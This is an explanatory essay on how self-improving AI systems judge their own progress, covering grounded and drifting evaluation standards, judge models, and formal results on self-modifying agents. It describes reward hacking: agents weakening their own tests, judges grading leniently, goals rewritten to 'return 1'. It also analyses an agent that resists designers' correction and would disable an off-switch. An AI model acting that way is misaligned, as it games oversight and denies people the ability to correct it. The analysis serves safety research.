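# Grounded and Ungrounded Evaluation Standards in Self-Improving AI Systems

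## What does it mean for a self-improving system's standard to be grounded?

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs. In the 1960s, long before any machine could attempt this, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines than people can would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation designs a more capable successor. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from the 2000s, rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would be beneficial. Parts of this process are now ordinary engineering. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, criticise and revise their own drafts, train on text they generated, and edit the software around them (the prompts, tools and memory that engineers call the harness).

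Each of these methods needs an evaluation standard, or evaluation basis, for telling better versions from worse ones. The evaluator applies this standard and may be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a human rater. A standard is grounded when its verdicts depend on something outside the system that the system's own judgments cannot determine, and ungrounded when they come only from the system's own outputs, beliefs or preferences. The difference matters because a system can drift, accepting a long series of changes that each count as a gain by its standard but ending up far from its original goal or from any real competence.

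### The improvement loop

In its simplest form, the loop starts with a current version, V. A proposer, often the system itself, suggests a change, such as a new line of code, a new prompt, or new weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The change produces a candidate, V′. An evaluator gives the candidate a score, S(V′), and an acceptance rule compares it with the current version's score, S(V). If S(V′) is higher, the candidate becomes the current version for the next round; otherwise the system discards it and keeps V.

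The last step separates this from ordinary quality control. Each round starts from the product of all earlier verdicts, so the effects of a slight bias in the evaluator can accumulate. If a judge scores longer answers slightly too high, one round of selection does hardly any harm, but after a thousand rounds the answers may be very long.

The loop does not specify what S measures, and "improvement" has no meaning until someone does. Suppose a rewrite of a list-sorting program doubles its speed but triples its memory use. The rewrite is an improvement on a large server, but on a small chip it may stop the program from running at all, so we can't tell whether it is an improvement by inspecting the rewrite alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, therefore includes the evaluator in its definition: self-improvement produces a better version,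 "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator".

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach the same point by considering a system with no standard. In their case, a model is trained only to reproduce text generated by its predecessor. The new model is a copy if training works perfectly, but if training is imperfect because the sample of text was finite or filtered, the models differ in ways that may be useful, neutral or harmful. Nothing in the procedure determines which changes count as progress. That requires a further objective, which they argue should be analysed as part of the loop.

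Experiments on revision show that the choice of standard can change how much a system appears to improve. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their translations of literary documents in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Adequacy, meaning how faithfully the translation carries the sense of the original, improved less, and less consistently. The revised text also moved towards the reviser's own writing habits. A judge of style would therefore have recorded much more progress than one who compared the translations with the originals. The survey also cites an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. However, unaided self-correction still seems to have some value when a model rechecks an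 explicit constraint that it can verify directly, such as a word limit.

### Two separate questions

A standard is fixed if the system cannot change it and rewritable otherwise. This is independent of whether the standard is grounded, which depends on where it gets its information, so four combinations are possible. Discussions of self-improvement often confuse these two distinctions.

| | Fixed | Rewritable |
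|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The rules of a game | A judge model revised against human labels |
| **Ungrounded** | A frozen internal utility function | Tests that an agent writes for itself |

A chess program that learns by playing itself generates every game it trains on, but the rules of chess determine who won. If the program is checkmated, it loses, however highly it rated its position, and it cannot change the rules.

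A judge model is a language model that grades the work of another model. In the grounded and rewritable case, the system retrains its judge as it runs and tests each new version against human-labelled examples to determine whether it is better than the one it replaces. The standard changes, but a bad revision shows up as disagreement with the labels.

The frozen utility function comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world, and the agent acts to maximize the expected number. Freezing the function stops the agent from changing its preferences but provides no outside information about whether those preferences were right. The agent can still learn about the world from observation and choose better actions as a result, but it never treats an observation as evidence that the function is mistaken.

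Tests that an agent writes for itself lack both protections. A coding agent that writes both the program and the tests can pass by weakening the tests, or it can misunderstand the task in the same way when writing each.

Whether a standard is grounded and whether the system can change it are separate questions because they call for different remedies. Locking a standard stops the system from loosening it but does not make it correct. Connecting a standard to outside facts makes correction possible, provided that the system cannot cut or edit the connection. For example, a sound answer key is grounded, but if the agent has permission to overwrite the file, it can change the standard, whatever the designers intended. Even a standard that is both grounded and fixed does not guarantee a good result, since a score can depend on real events and still be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people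 actually want.

Both distinctions come in degrees, and how grounded a standard is depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A judge that runs as a separate program is outside the model it grades in a narrow sense. But if both are copies of the same model, they probably share its misconceptions, so the judge's verdict is much weaker evidence than a proof checker's.

### What can drift, and why the score may not show it

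Three things can change over successive rounds of self-improvement, and one is the system's competence. Zenil and colleagues discuss model collapse, the loss of rare cases and variety that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. A system that has collapsed in this way has become worse at its task, whatever its aim.

A system's goals can also drift while its competence holds up. A research assistant might start out looking for true results and, after many accepted changes, end up looking for results that reviewers will like. It may have become better at programming and writing along the way, so tests of those skills would not catch the change.

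Lastly, the standard itself can drift, meaning that the evaluator's verdicts on identical work get worse. If a judge rejects an essay in January and accepts the same essay in June, the judge has changed, but the change could equally be a correction. Telling drift from correction requires a check other than the judge.

Chen and colleagues concede that their classification does not cover this last problem. It records which part of a system a method improves and who validates the result, but it takes the objective as given, so it does not record whether the current criterion is still the right one.

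A drifting standard is hard to detect because the score that would reveal a decline is calculated using that same standard. In a hypothetical example, a system answers 100 questions, and its score is the number of answers its judge accepts. The older version gets 70 right, and the original judge accepts those 70 plus 5 wrong ones, for a score of 75. The system then changes itself and retrains its judge. The newer version gets only 66 right, but the retrained judge accepts those 66 plus 14 wrong ones, for a score of 80.

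| Scored by | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 75 | 69 |
| Revised judge | 75 | 80 |
| Answer key | 70 | 66 |

The system's log shows a score of 75 followed by 80, so the system keeps the change under its acceptance rule. If the judge had become more lenient toward all work, regrading the older version's answers would reveal it, because their score would rise too. In the example, that score stays at 75 because the judge has become more lenient only toward the mistakes the newer version makes, as one would expect if the same model produces both the answers and the judgements.

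Keeping a copy of the original judge helps somewhat. It scores the newer version at 69, so the two judges now disagree about which version is better. But a real improvement in judging would also produce a disagreement, and nothing inside the system shows which judge is right. The answer key does show this, because it is an anchor, a fixed outside reference for checking a changing system or evaluator.

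Zenil and colleagues argue that when one family of models supplies the proposal, the target and the judgement, a rising score may show only that the system's parts increasingly agree with each other. They contrast this with science, whose institutions are reliable, when they are, because a measurement or a failed replication can overturn a conjecture no matter how much its author likes it.

### Bounded, open-ended and closed

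The terms used in the literature do not exactly match the table of four combinations. Chen and colleagues divide the field into "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, which also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. They expect bounded methods to converge, and hold that open-ended ones may in principle drift in any direction.

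Each of those definitions answers both whether the standard can change and whether it has an outside anchor. Bounded self-refinement has a fixed, grounded standard, while open-ended self-improvement has a rewritable one with no outside anchor. A frozen internal utility function fits neither definition because it is fixed but not external. A judge that changes under the control of human labels also fits neither, because its criteria change while its anchor stays in place. Omitting this second case matters because a designer may want a standard that can improve while staying grounded.

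The division describes current research well enough. By the survey's count, nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded self-refinement, and the fewest study systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. The survey also ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and finds that demonstrated self-improvement tends to follow that ranking. The counts are approximate, since only one annotator checked the classification. The most advanced work happens inside the large AI companies and is visible only to the extent that they publish it.

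Chen and colleagues classify validation by the role people play in it. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, the validation signal is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. A closed-loop system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

Zenil and colleagues call a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. This definition does not depend on whether people take part. A system may be autonomous in its operation, because it needs little human labour, or in its computation, because it writes its own code and schedules its own searches. Neither kind of autonomy isolates it from correction. An automated laboratory could read instruments, run experiments and submit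 its conjectures to independent checkers for months without human help, and the results would still reveal its errors.

The two tests can classify the same system in opposite ways. Suppose a theorem prover invents its own conjectures, writes its own proofs and trains on the successes without supervision. It is a closed loop by the survey's test but open by the test of Zenil and colleagues, because a sound proof checker rejects an invalid derivation however confident the model is. They say the same of self-play in chess or Go, and of programs that rewrite code for speed against a trusted benchmark. In all of these, the outside standard remains even if the share of human-written material approaches zero. Conversely, a manager who approves every change after reading only the system's own summary of its merits is in the loop but adds almost no outside information.

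External grounding can come from sources other than human text or human approval, such as a sensor reading or a failed experiment. Even a large body of human writing may not provide it if the writing repeats what the model already contains.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* also makes the much more ambitious claims that training on next-word prediction cannot by itself produce an ideal learner and that self-improvement will need explicit models such as programs and equations. One can accept the distinction between autonomy and isolation without taking a view on either claim.

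The distinction is hard to apply to the most ambitious kinds of self-improvement because the evaluator has to improve too. A chess score defines a bounded task and never needs revision, but a system that investigates an unfamiliar physical process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build, and which apparent regularities are artefacts of the instruments. It also helps construct the tests that could prove it wrong. Forbidding the system to change its standard would rule out much of what people hope such a system might do, so a standard is not defective just because the system can rewrite it. Zenil and colleagues ask that the revised standard can still be checked against something the system did not generate.

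### Measuring the loop at Anthropic

These distinctions now matter in practice because AI companies use their models to build the next ones. Generating candidate changes has become very easy, so evaluation is now the bottleneck. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. It states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company allocates its computing power.

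Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, written for Reuters, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and that it collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work as of August. Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of the work measured. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the February share led by Claude as below 1%, and explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human oversight.

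Claude also did the rating. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how far AI took part, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of automation.

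This index measures an improvement loop but is not part of the loop's acceptance rule, because it does not decide which version of Claude the company keeps. It still has the weakness that its judge belongs to the model family being judged. The work records exist independently of the judge's opinion, but the judge decides whether a record counts as "leads". It gave roughly two thirds of the work the neighbouring label, "collaborates", so a modest change in where it draws the line between the two would change the headline figure considerably. The February and August figures are comparable only if the judge drew that line in the same place both times. BusinessToday notes that Anthropic lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the method's difficulties.

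Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor these measurements among other things. METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, has already carried out a separate outside check, examining company data and interviewing employees over about 11 weeks from August to October 2026. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its belief that AI assistance accounted for much of the difference. This evidence about the speed of progress supports the general picture but doesn't confirm the 26%.

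METR's check also has limits. Its researchers cautioned that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Most outsiders also cannot examine the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

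## Will an agent that can rewrite its own goal do so?

An agent that can rewrite its own goal could adopt one that every outcome satisfies, and so get a perfect score without doing anything. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a capable agent would normally leave its goal alone and protect it from changes by others. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone counteracts it, without implying that the systems have feelings.

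An agent chooses among actions by predicting their results and ranking those results by its current goal. Editing the goal is one such action. It would produce a future agent that works towards something else and so probably achieves less of the current goal than one that still pursued it. By this argument, the edit ranks poorly, so the agent does not make it.

This ranking requires a definite goal, and Omohundro expected self-improving systems to give themselves one. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on the paper from his own website, gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers and must decide which to play at any moment, using weights from a utility function. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates the protective step with a chess robot that resists attempts to add checkers to its utility function,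 because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro claimed that almost all systems will try to preserve their goals. The 2013 text mentions exceptions such as a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. These agents accept a change because refusing it would be worse by their present goals.

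The argument assumes that the agent ranks results by its present goal and foresees how an edit will change its behaviour. Either assumption could be false for a given agent.

### An action that also picks the next agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They start from a standard model in which, at each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The history, h, is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every history. The agent also has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible percept.

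The utility function, u, gives each step a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history up to that point. The agent multiplies the second step's number by a discount factor, γ, the third by γ², and so on, so that later steps count for less, and then adds the numbers up. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

To allow self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts. The first part acts on the world, as a chess move does. The second part names the policy, πₜ₊₁, that will pick the next action. In another version of the model the second part names the next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and the next policy is then whichever one is best by that function. An agent that names its current policy or function leaves itself unchanged. (Some policies have to go without a name, because there are always more rules for choosing among actions than there are actions.)

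The agent in this model can make any available modification at any time, which is a deliberate exaggeration of its freedom. If even this agent makes no harmful changes, a more restricted one has fewer opportunities to make them.

The main technical assumption is that neither the belief nor any utility function depends on the record of modifications. No utility function therefore assigns positive or negative value to self-modification itself, and the environment never changes merely because the agent has edited itself. This excludes Omohundro's exceptions, where a buyer or a victor treats the agent differently because its goals have changed.

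### Three ways to value the same change

The paper's running example is a general-purpose agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins, and its initial utility function, u₁, equals the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, one command replaces the agent's utility function with "return 1", which gives the maximum score whatever happens.

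Whether the agent uses this command depends on its value function, which is its formula for scoring an action together with everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions.

| Agent | Value of an action taken after history h | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | The future one | The current one |
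| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, π)] | The current one | The current one |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁)] | The current one | The one the action selects |

In these formulas, h′ is the history after the action and the percept that follows it, and E is an average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's belief. V is the value of all later steps. The subscript in Vₜ means that the current function, uₜ, scores those later steps too.

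An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Let each time step be one game, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let γ be 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games when it tries. After switching to "return 1", it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it moves at random and wins 5%. It plays the current game properly and switches in the same step, which the formal model permits.

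If the agent never switches, all three formulas give 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9² × 0.6 + … = 0.6/0.1 = 6. Their values for switching differ.

| Agent | Keep u₁ | Switch to "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps u₁ |

The hedonistic agent scores every game by the new function, which gives 1 each time, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent scores by wins but expects to keep playing as it does now, so it sees no loss from the switch. The realistic agent also scores by wins, but it expects a 60% chance of winning the current game and a 5% chance of winning each later one, which gives 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.05/0.1) = 1.05. Measured in wins, the switch's actual value is 1.05 for all three agents.

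### Why the hedonistic and ignorant agents fail

Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing "return 1" is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, whatever it does on the board (Theorem 14). No step can score above 1, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and always choosing "return 1" guarantees that maximum.

The hedonistic formula assumes that the current policy continues, but the theorem also holds for a variant that correctly predicts the change of policy. This variant would still rewrite its goal. It predicts that it will stop winning, but gives the losses no weight because the new function will score them. The paper leaves open the details that determine what the agent does afterwards. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop. It might equally be indifferent to being shut down.

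The ignorant agent has a different fault, which is that it doesn't take its choice of successor into account. Everitt and colleagues prove that the ignorant formula gives the same value to any two policies that act identically on the world and differ only in which successor they name after some history (Theorem 15). The choice of successor could affect that value through the utility function, the belief or the agent's later actions. The first two are assumed not to depend on modifications, and the formula computes later actions as if the current policy were still choosing them. The agent may therefore pick a terrible successor. A designer could easily build such an agent by accident, by giving it a world model in which actions affect only the outside world. A robot with that kind of model might damage its own computer without having counted the damage as a loss.

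### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The realistic agent does well by its original utility function, u₁, almost by definition, as the paper acknowledges, because its formula correctly forecasts that utility. The substantial claim is that this remains true after any number of modifications. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then every policy the agent later adopts picks actions that are as good by u₁ as the initial policy's, for every sequence of percepts it might meet (Theorem 16).

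The proof is by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose that the policy in use at some later step is also optimal by u₁, and that one of the available successors would make a worse move after some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a probability above zero, so this worse move lowers the successor's expected value. Naming that successor would then be worse than naming the original policy, so an optimal policy does not name it. The successor it names must therefore also be optimal by u₁.

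The agent may still modify itself, for example by adopting a faster program that plays the same moves or an equally good opening. A successor may even contain bad instructions for positions that will never arise given the actions the agent takes.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. In his model, too, a policy selects both an action and the next policy, and he shows that an optimal agent keeps its own policy. One of his conditions is that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thought this reasonable because an agent has no motive to change without gain, but his result depends heavily on it. The ignorant chess agent values both options at 6, so under this condition it stays as it is. Without the condition, it might switch and collect 1.05. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant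 agents, so it does not separate a safe design from an unsafe one. Hibbard proves that a non-modifying optimal policy exists, whereas Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

### Requiring a proof

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that already finds the best action in every situation. The Gödel machine applies the same rule without that assumption. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that starts with an ordinary and perhaps poor problem solver and runs a proof searcher beside it. The program contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each, a statement of the form

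u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(do not switch now).

When the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine accepts a rewrite only if it is also better than waiting.

The machine can rewrite even its utility function, but both sides of the inequality use the present u. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can adopt a new utility function only if it is provably better according to the old one. The chess agent would have to prove that 1.05 > 6, which is impossible if its axioms are true.

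The realistic agent acts on an estimate, but the Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. It therefore forgoes every real improvement that is unprovable or whose proof takes more time or memory than it has. Its guarantee also depends on its axioms, since a valid proof from a false description of the environment can lead it to make a harmful rewrite. Proofs about a successor that reasons by the same rules raise a further difficulty, which the next section covers.

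An agent that keeps its goal may still give up its ability to improve. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which a Gödel machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher it uses to find improvements.

### A stable goal may be a bad one

Theorem 16 places almost no conditions on what u₁ rewards. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign by mistake, so the chess agent gets 1 for a loss and 0 for a win, and it loses 95% of its games. Under u₁, keeping this goal is worth 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. If the agent switched to the intended goal, it would lose only 40% of later games, so switching is worth 0.95 + 0.9 × (0.4/0.1) = 4.55. Since switching is worth less, the agent keeps the mistaken goal, by the same reasoning that led the earlier agent to keep the intended one.

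A goal can thus remain stable without grounding in outside information about whether it is right. The realistic agent's standard is rewritable, but it behaves like a fixed one because the agent never has a reason to change it for something worse by its own measure. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by u₁, assuming that u₁ captures what people want. They add that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original function is bad.

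As with the frozen utility function described earlier, experience can correct the agent's beliefs but not its goal. Hibbard observes that an agent cannot recognise a more accurate model by using its existing model to look ahead, and has to learn it from its past interactions.

Ordinary improvement loops also use both ways of scoring. In the earlier example of a system that retrained its judge, the logged score rose from 75 to 80 because the newer judge scored the newer version, which is how the hedonistic agent values a change. The original judge gave the newer version 69, so a loop that relied on it would have rejected the change. This would have been correct, since the newer version's score against the answer key also fell. But if the retraining had fixed a fault in the judge, relying on the original could have blocked a real improvement.

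Everitt and colleagues name three drawbacks of the realistic design, all of which arise because the agent doesn't let a later standard overrule its present one. The best known concerns corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. Suppose the chess agent's designers decide they wanted a tutor that lets beginners win, and the corrected agent would win only 20% of its games. Accepting the correction after the current game is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.1) = 2.4 by u₁, against 6 for carrying on as before, so the agent would give up as much as 3.6 to prevent it. None of the three theorems covers a change that someone else makes, so this resistance is an inference from the agent's values, not a theorem, but the inference is hard to avoid.

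The same calculation applies to threats. If the designers could credibly threaten to switch the agent off after the current game, refusing the correction would be worth only 0.6 and accepting it would be worth 2.4, so the agent would accept. Omohundro described this kind of exception. The agent complies because of the threat, so it would have no reason to comply if it found a way to disable the switch.

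A second problem arises when designers try to have the agent learn its goal over time by letting its utility function change as evidence comes in. A realistic agent judges each change by its current utility function, so it has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

Finally, self-modification may reduce exploration. An agent may need to try apparently inferior actions occasionally to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong. Methods that force this exploration usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove them. That would weaken the outside check on its beliefs, which were the only part of the design that had one.

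The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so the agent could still get a perfect score by tampering with the program that sends the rewards.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent finds the best action every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that even an agent close to perfect can lose more than a little through self-modification. They use the model of Everitt and colleagues to study what they call an ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices fall short of the best available by at most a small amount, ε, of discounted utility.

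Suppose that such an agent starts within ε of the best and then modifies itself freely. By step t, the expected utility that it loses from then on, compared with acting by its original policy, can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term comes from discounting. At step 1, a loss of size δ that begins at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent may ignore discounted losses of up to ε when it chooses at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with t. The second term is the largest possible loss.

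With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.8 at step 21, about 6.8 at step 41 and the full 10 at step 45. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the agent can lose everything by step 6.

Tětek and colleagues show that such losses can occur by constructing a chain of policies, each of which specifies the next, that act well up to a certain step and badly from then on. A chess version could win 60% of its first 39 games and then lose every game from the 40th onwards. Discounted to the first game, all those future losses add up to only 6 × 0.9³⁹, or just under 0.1, so the agent's initial choice counts as nearly perfect even though the agent is useless to anyone who depends on it at game 40.

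This hardly matters by the agent's own discounted utility. It matters to people who want the agent to perform well in the long run and included a discount factor only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, which Tětek and colleagues think is the likely situation. An undiscounted goal would remove the particular trick the chain relies on. Schmidhuber's standard example of a goal for the Gödel machine is a plain sum of expected rewards over the machine's lifetime, so a large loss late in life counts as much as an equally large early one.

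An agent that cannot modify itself could also play well for 39 games and then lose on purpose, if its program included a counter. The paper's contrast between the two kinds of agent therefore depends on the assumption that a non-modifying ε-optimizer stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, which rules out this behavior. A self-modifying agent loses the guarantee that its later decisions will be as careful as its first, because a different agent may be making them.

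Mistakes of knowledge, by contrast, do not compound. Tětek and colleagues consider a perfect optimizer whose utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at any step. With or without self-modification, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), a bound that does not grow with time. The 2ε arises because errors on two actions can add up. For example, if the actions are truly worth 1 and 0.9 per step but the agent's function gives both 0.95, each value is off by only 0.05, yet the agent may choose the worse action every time. It then loses 0.1 per step, which for γ = 0.9 totals 1 out of a possible 10. The loss from a slightly wrong belief about the environment, or from a discount factor that is somewhat too low, also has a constant bound. In each case the agent perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong target, so Theorem 16 applies to that target.

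This is reassuring only when the original error is small. At ε = 0.5 the bound already equals 10, the most the agent could lose, and the reversed chess goal is off by 1 at every step. The result also gives no reason to expect the error to shrink, since an agent that perfectly preserves its goal also preserves even a small error in it.

The exponential result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. Their analysis allows any errors below a fixed size, and an agent with random errors might behave quite differently. They also suspect that telling the agent about its fallibility might not help, since its reasoning about that fallibility would be subject to the same errors.

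They also claim that Theorem 16 holds only "almost surely", meaning except in cases of probability zero, and that a counterexample to the stronger statement is easy to find. This objection seems weak here, because both papers assume that the belief gives every percept a nonzero probability, so no finite sequence of percepts has probability zero.

More importantly, the model omits any means for people to correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues read their result as a reason for more research on such means. Being imprecise would not make the agent easier to correct. In the tutor example, accepting the correction lowers the outcome's value by 3.6 on the agent's own measure. An agent whose errors stay below 0.1 would notice a drop that large and would block the correction if it could do so with little loss, although the same margin of error would let it lose every game from the 40th onwards.

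## What does a self-consistency requirement rule out?

The realistic agent keeps its first goal, good or bad, because it approves a successor only if the successor serves that goal well. This approval is a self-consistency criterion, meaning a test only of whether a system agrees with itself. Such tests need no answer key or human judge, so a system can apply them even to work that nobody else can check. But "self-consistency" can refer to three different requirements, and a system can meet one while failing another.

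### Three requirements with one name

Output agreement requires a system's outputs to be consistent with one another. Suppose a language model is asked for 17 × 24 ten times and answers 408 six times and 418 four times. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and an evaluator can tell this without knowing the product. A model that answers 418 all ten times passes. A wider test could also include 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. If the model correctly answered 340 and 68, which add up to 408, the evaluator would see a conflict with 418 but wouldn't know which answer was wrong. If the model instead answered 78 for 17 × 4, it would still pass, because 340 and 78 add up to 418.

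Self-endorsement requires a version to prefer its own standard to the alternatives when it judges them by that standard. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, describes an everyday failure. One evening he starts a computer game, planning to stop at midnight. At midnight he values the next ten minutes much more than any time after them, so he plays until 12:10, then reasons the same way again, and keeps playing until sunrise. Earlier in the evening he would have chosen not to weigh time like this, so his way of weighing time does not endorse itself.

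Successor endorsement requires each version to approve the next, so it blocks any change that the current version recognises as a loss. The hedonistic chess agent passes this test when it switches to "return 1" because it rates the switch at 10. But it fails self-endorsement because it rates staying as it is at only 6.

| Requirement | Rules out | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Answers that contradict each other | A mistake the system makes every time |
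| Self-endorsement | A standard that recommends its own replacement | Almost any goal, good or bad |
| Successor endorsement | A change that looks bad to the current version | A long series of small changes |

Some training methods reward a model for output agreement, and a later section covers their results.

### Almost any goal passes the self-endorsement test

One can think of self-endorsement as a procedure that takes a standard, uses it to rank all the available standards, and returns the one ranked highest. A standard endorses itself if the procedure can return the standard it was given, which mathematicians call a fixed point. A great many standards are fixed points, so self-endorsement alone cannot identify the right one.

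The research assistant started out looking for true results and ended up looking for results that reviewers like. It could have either of those goals, or the constant function "return 1", which scores every paper as a success. If each of these three possible agents wrote 100 papers a year, they might do as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Scored by | Agent seeking truth | Agent seeking approval | Agent with "return 1" |
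|---|---|---|---|
| True results | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Results reviewers like | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| "Return 1" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under each goal in the table, no other agent scores higher than the agent with that goal, so all three goals are fixed points. The constant function passes only because it gives every agent the same score. An agent with this function has no reason to change its goal or to object if someone else changes it.

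Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals applies to wrong goals as well as right ones, so the pattern is general. The assistant would have passed the self-consistency test on its first day, when its goal was truth, and still passes now that its goal is approval, so only a comparison with the original goal would reveal the change.

A self-consistency requirement rules out a few goals but leaves nearly every candidate in place. An agent that wants above all to want something else would change its goal at the first opportunity, and agents that fall under Omohundro's exceptions would also accept a change.

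Standards for belief have the same problem. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines minds that expect the opposite of whatever has usually happened. When asked why they keep using a method that never works, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their own rule is a reason to expect it to work now.

His more ordinary example is an urn from which someone has drawn 3 red balls and 6 white ones. If the maker of the urn picked a fixed chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls, 7 of the remaining 11 are red, so the chance is 7/11. Both calculations are correct, and checking them for consistency won't show which one to use, because that depends on how the maker filled the urn.

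### Small steps that every version approves

Successor endorsement looks stricter, since every change needs the approval of a version that existed before it. Alexander uses a story about an imaginary Gandhi to show how it can fail. Someone offers this Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because, as a pacifist, he does not want the deaths that would follow. He is then offered $1 million for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again.

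Suppose each pill Gandhi takes lowers his reluctance to murder by one percentage point, and that at every stage he is comfortable losing up to five more points. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, at 95% of his original reluctance. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with 90%. The 90% Gandhi is in turn comfortable with 85%. After 100 pills, he has become a murderer, a change the original Gandhi refused to make in one step.

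In general, let d measure the distance between two versions, V₀ the original, and e the largest change that any version will approve. After n approved changes,

d(V₀, Vₙ) ≤ n × e.

If e is 5 points, 20 approvals can move the system 100 points from V₀. If the rule instead compares every candidate with V₀, the distance can never exceed 5 points, however many approvals there are.

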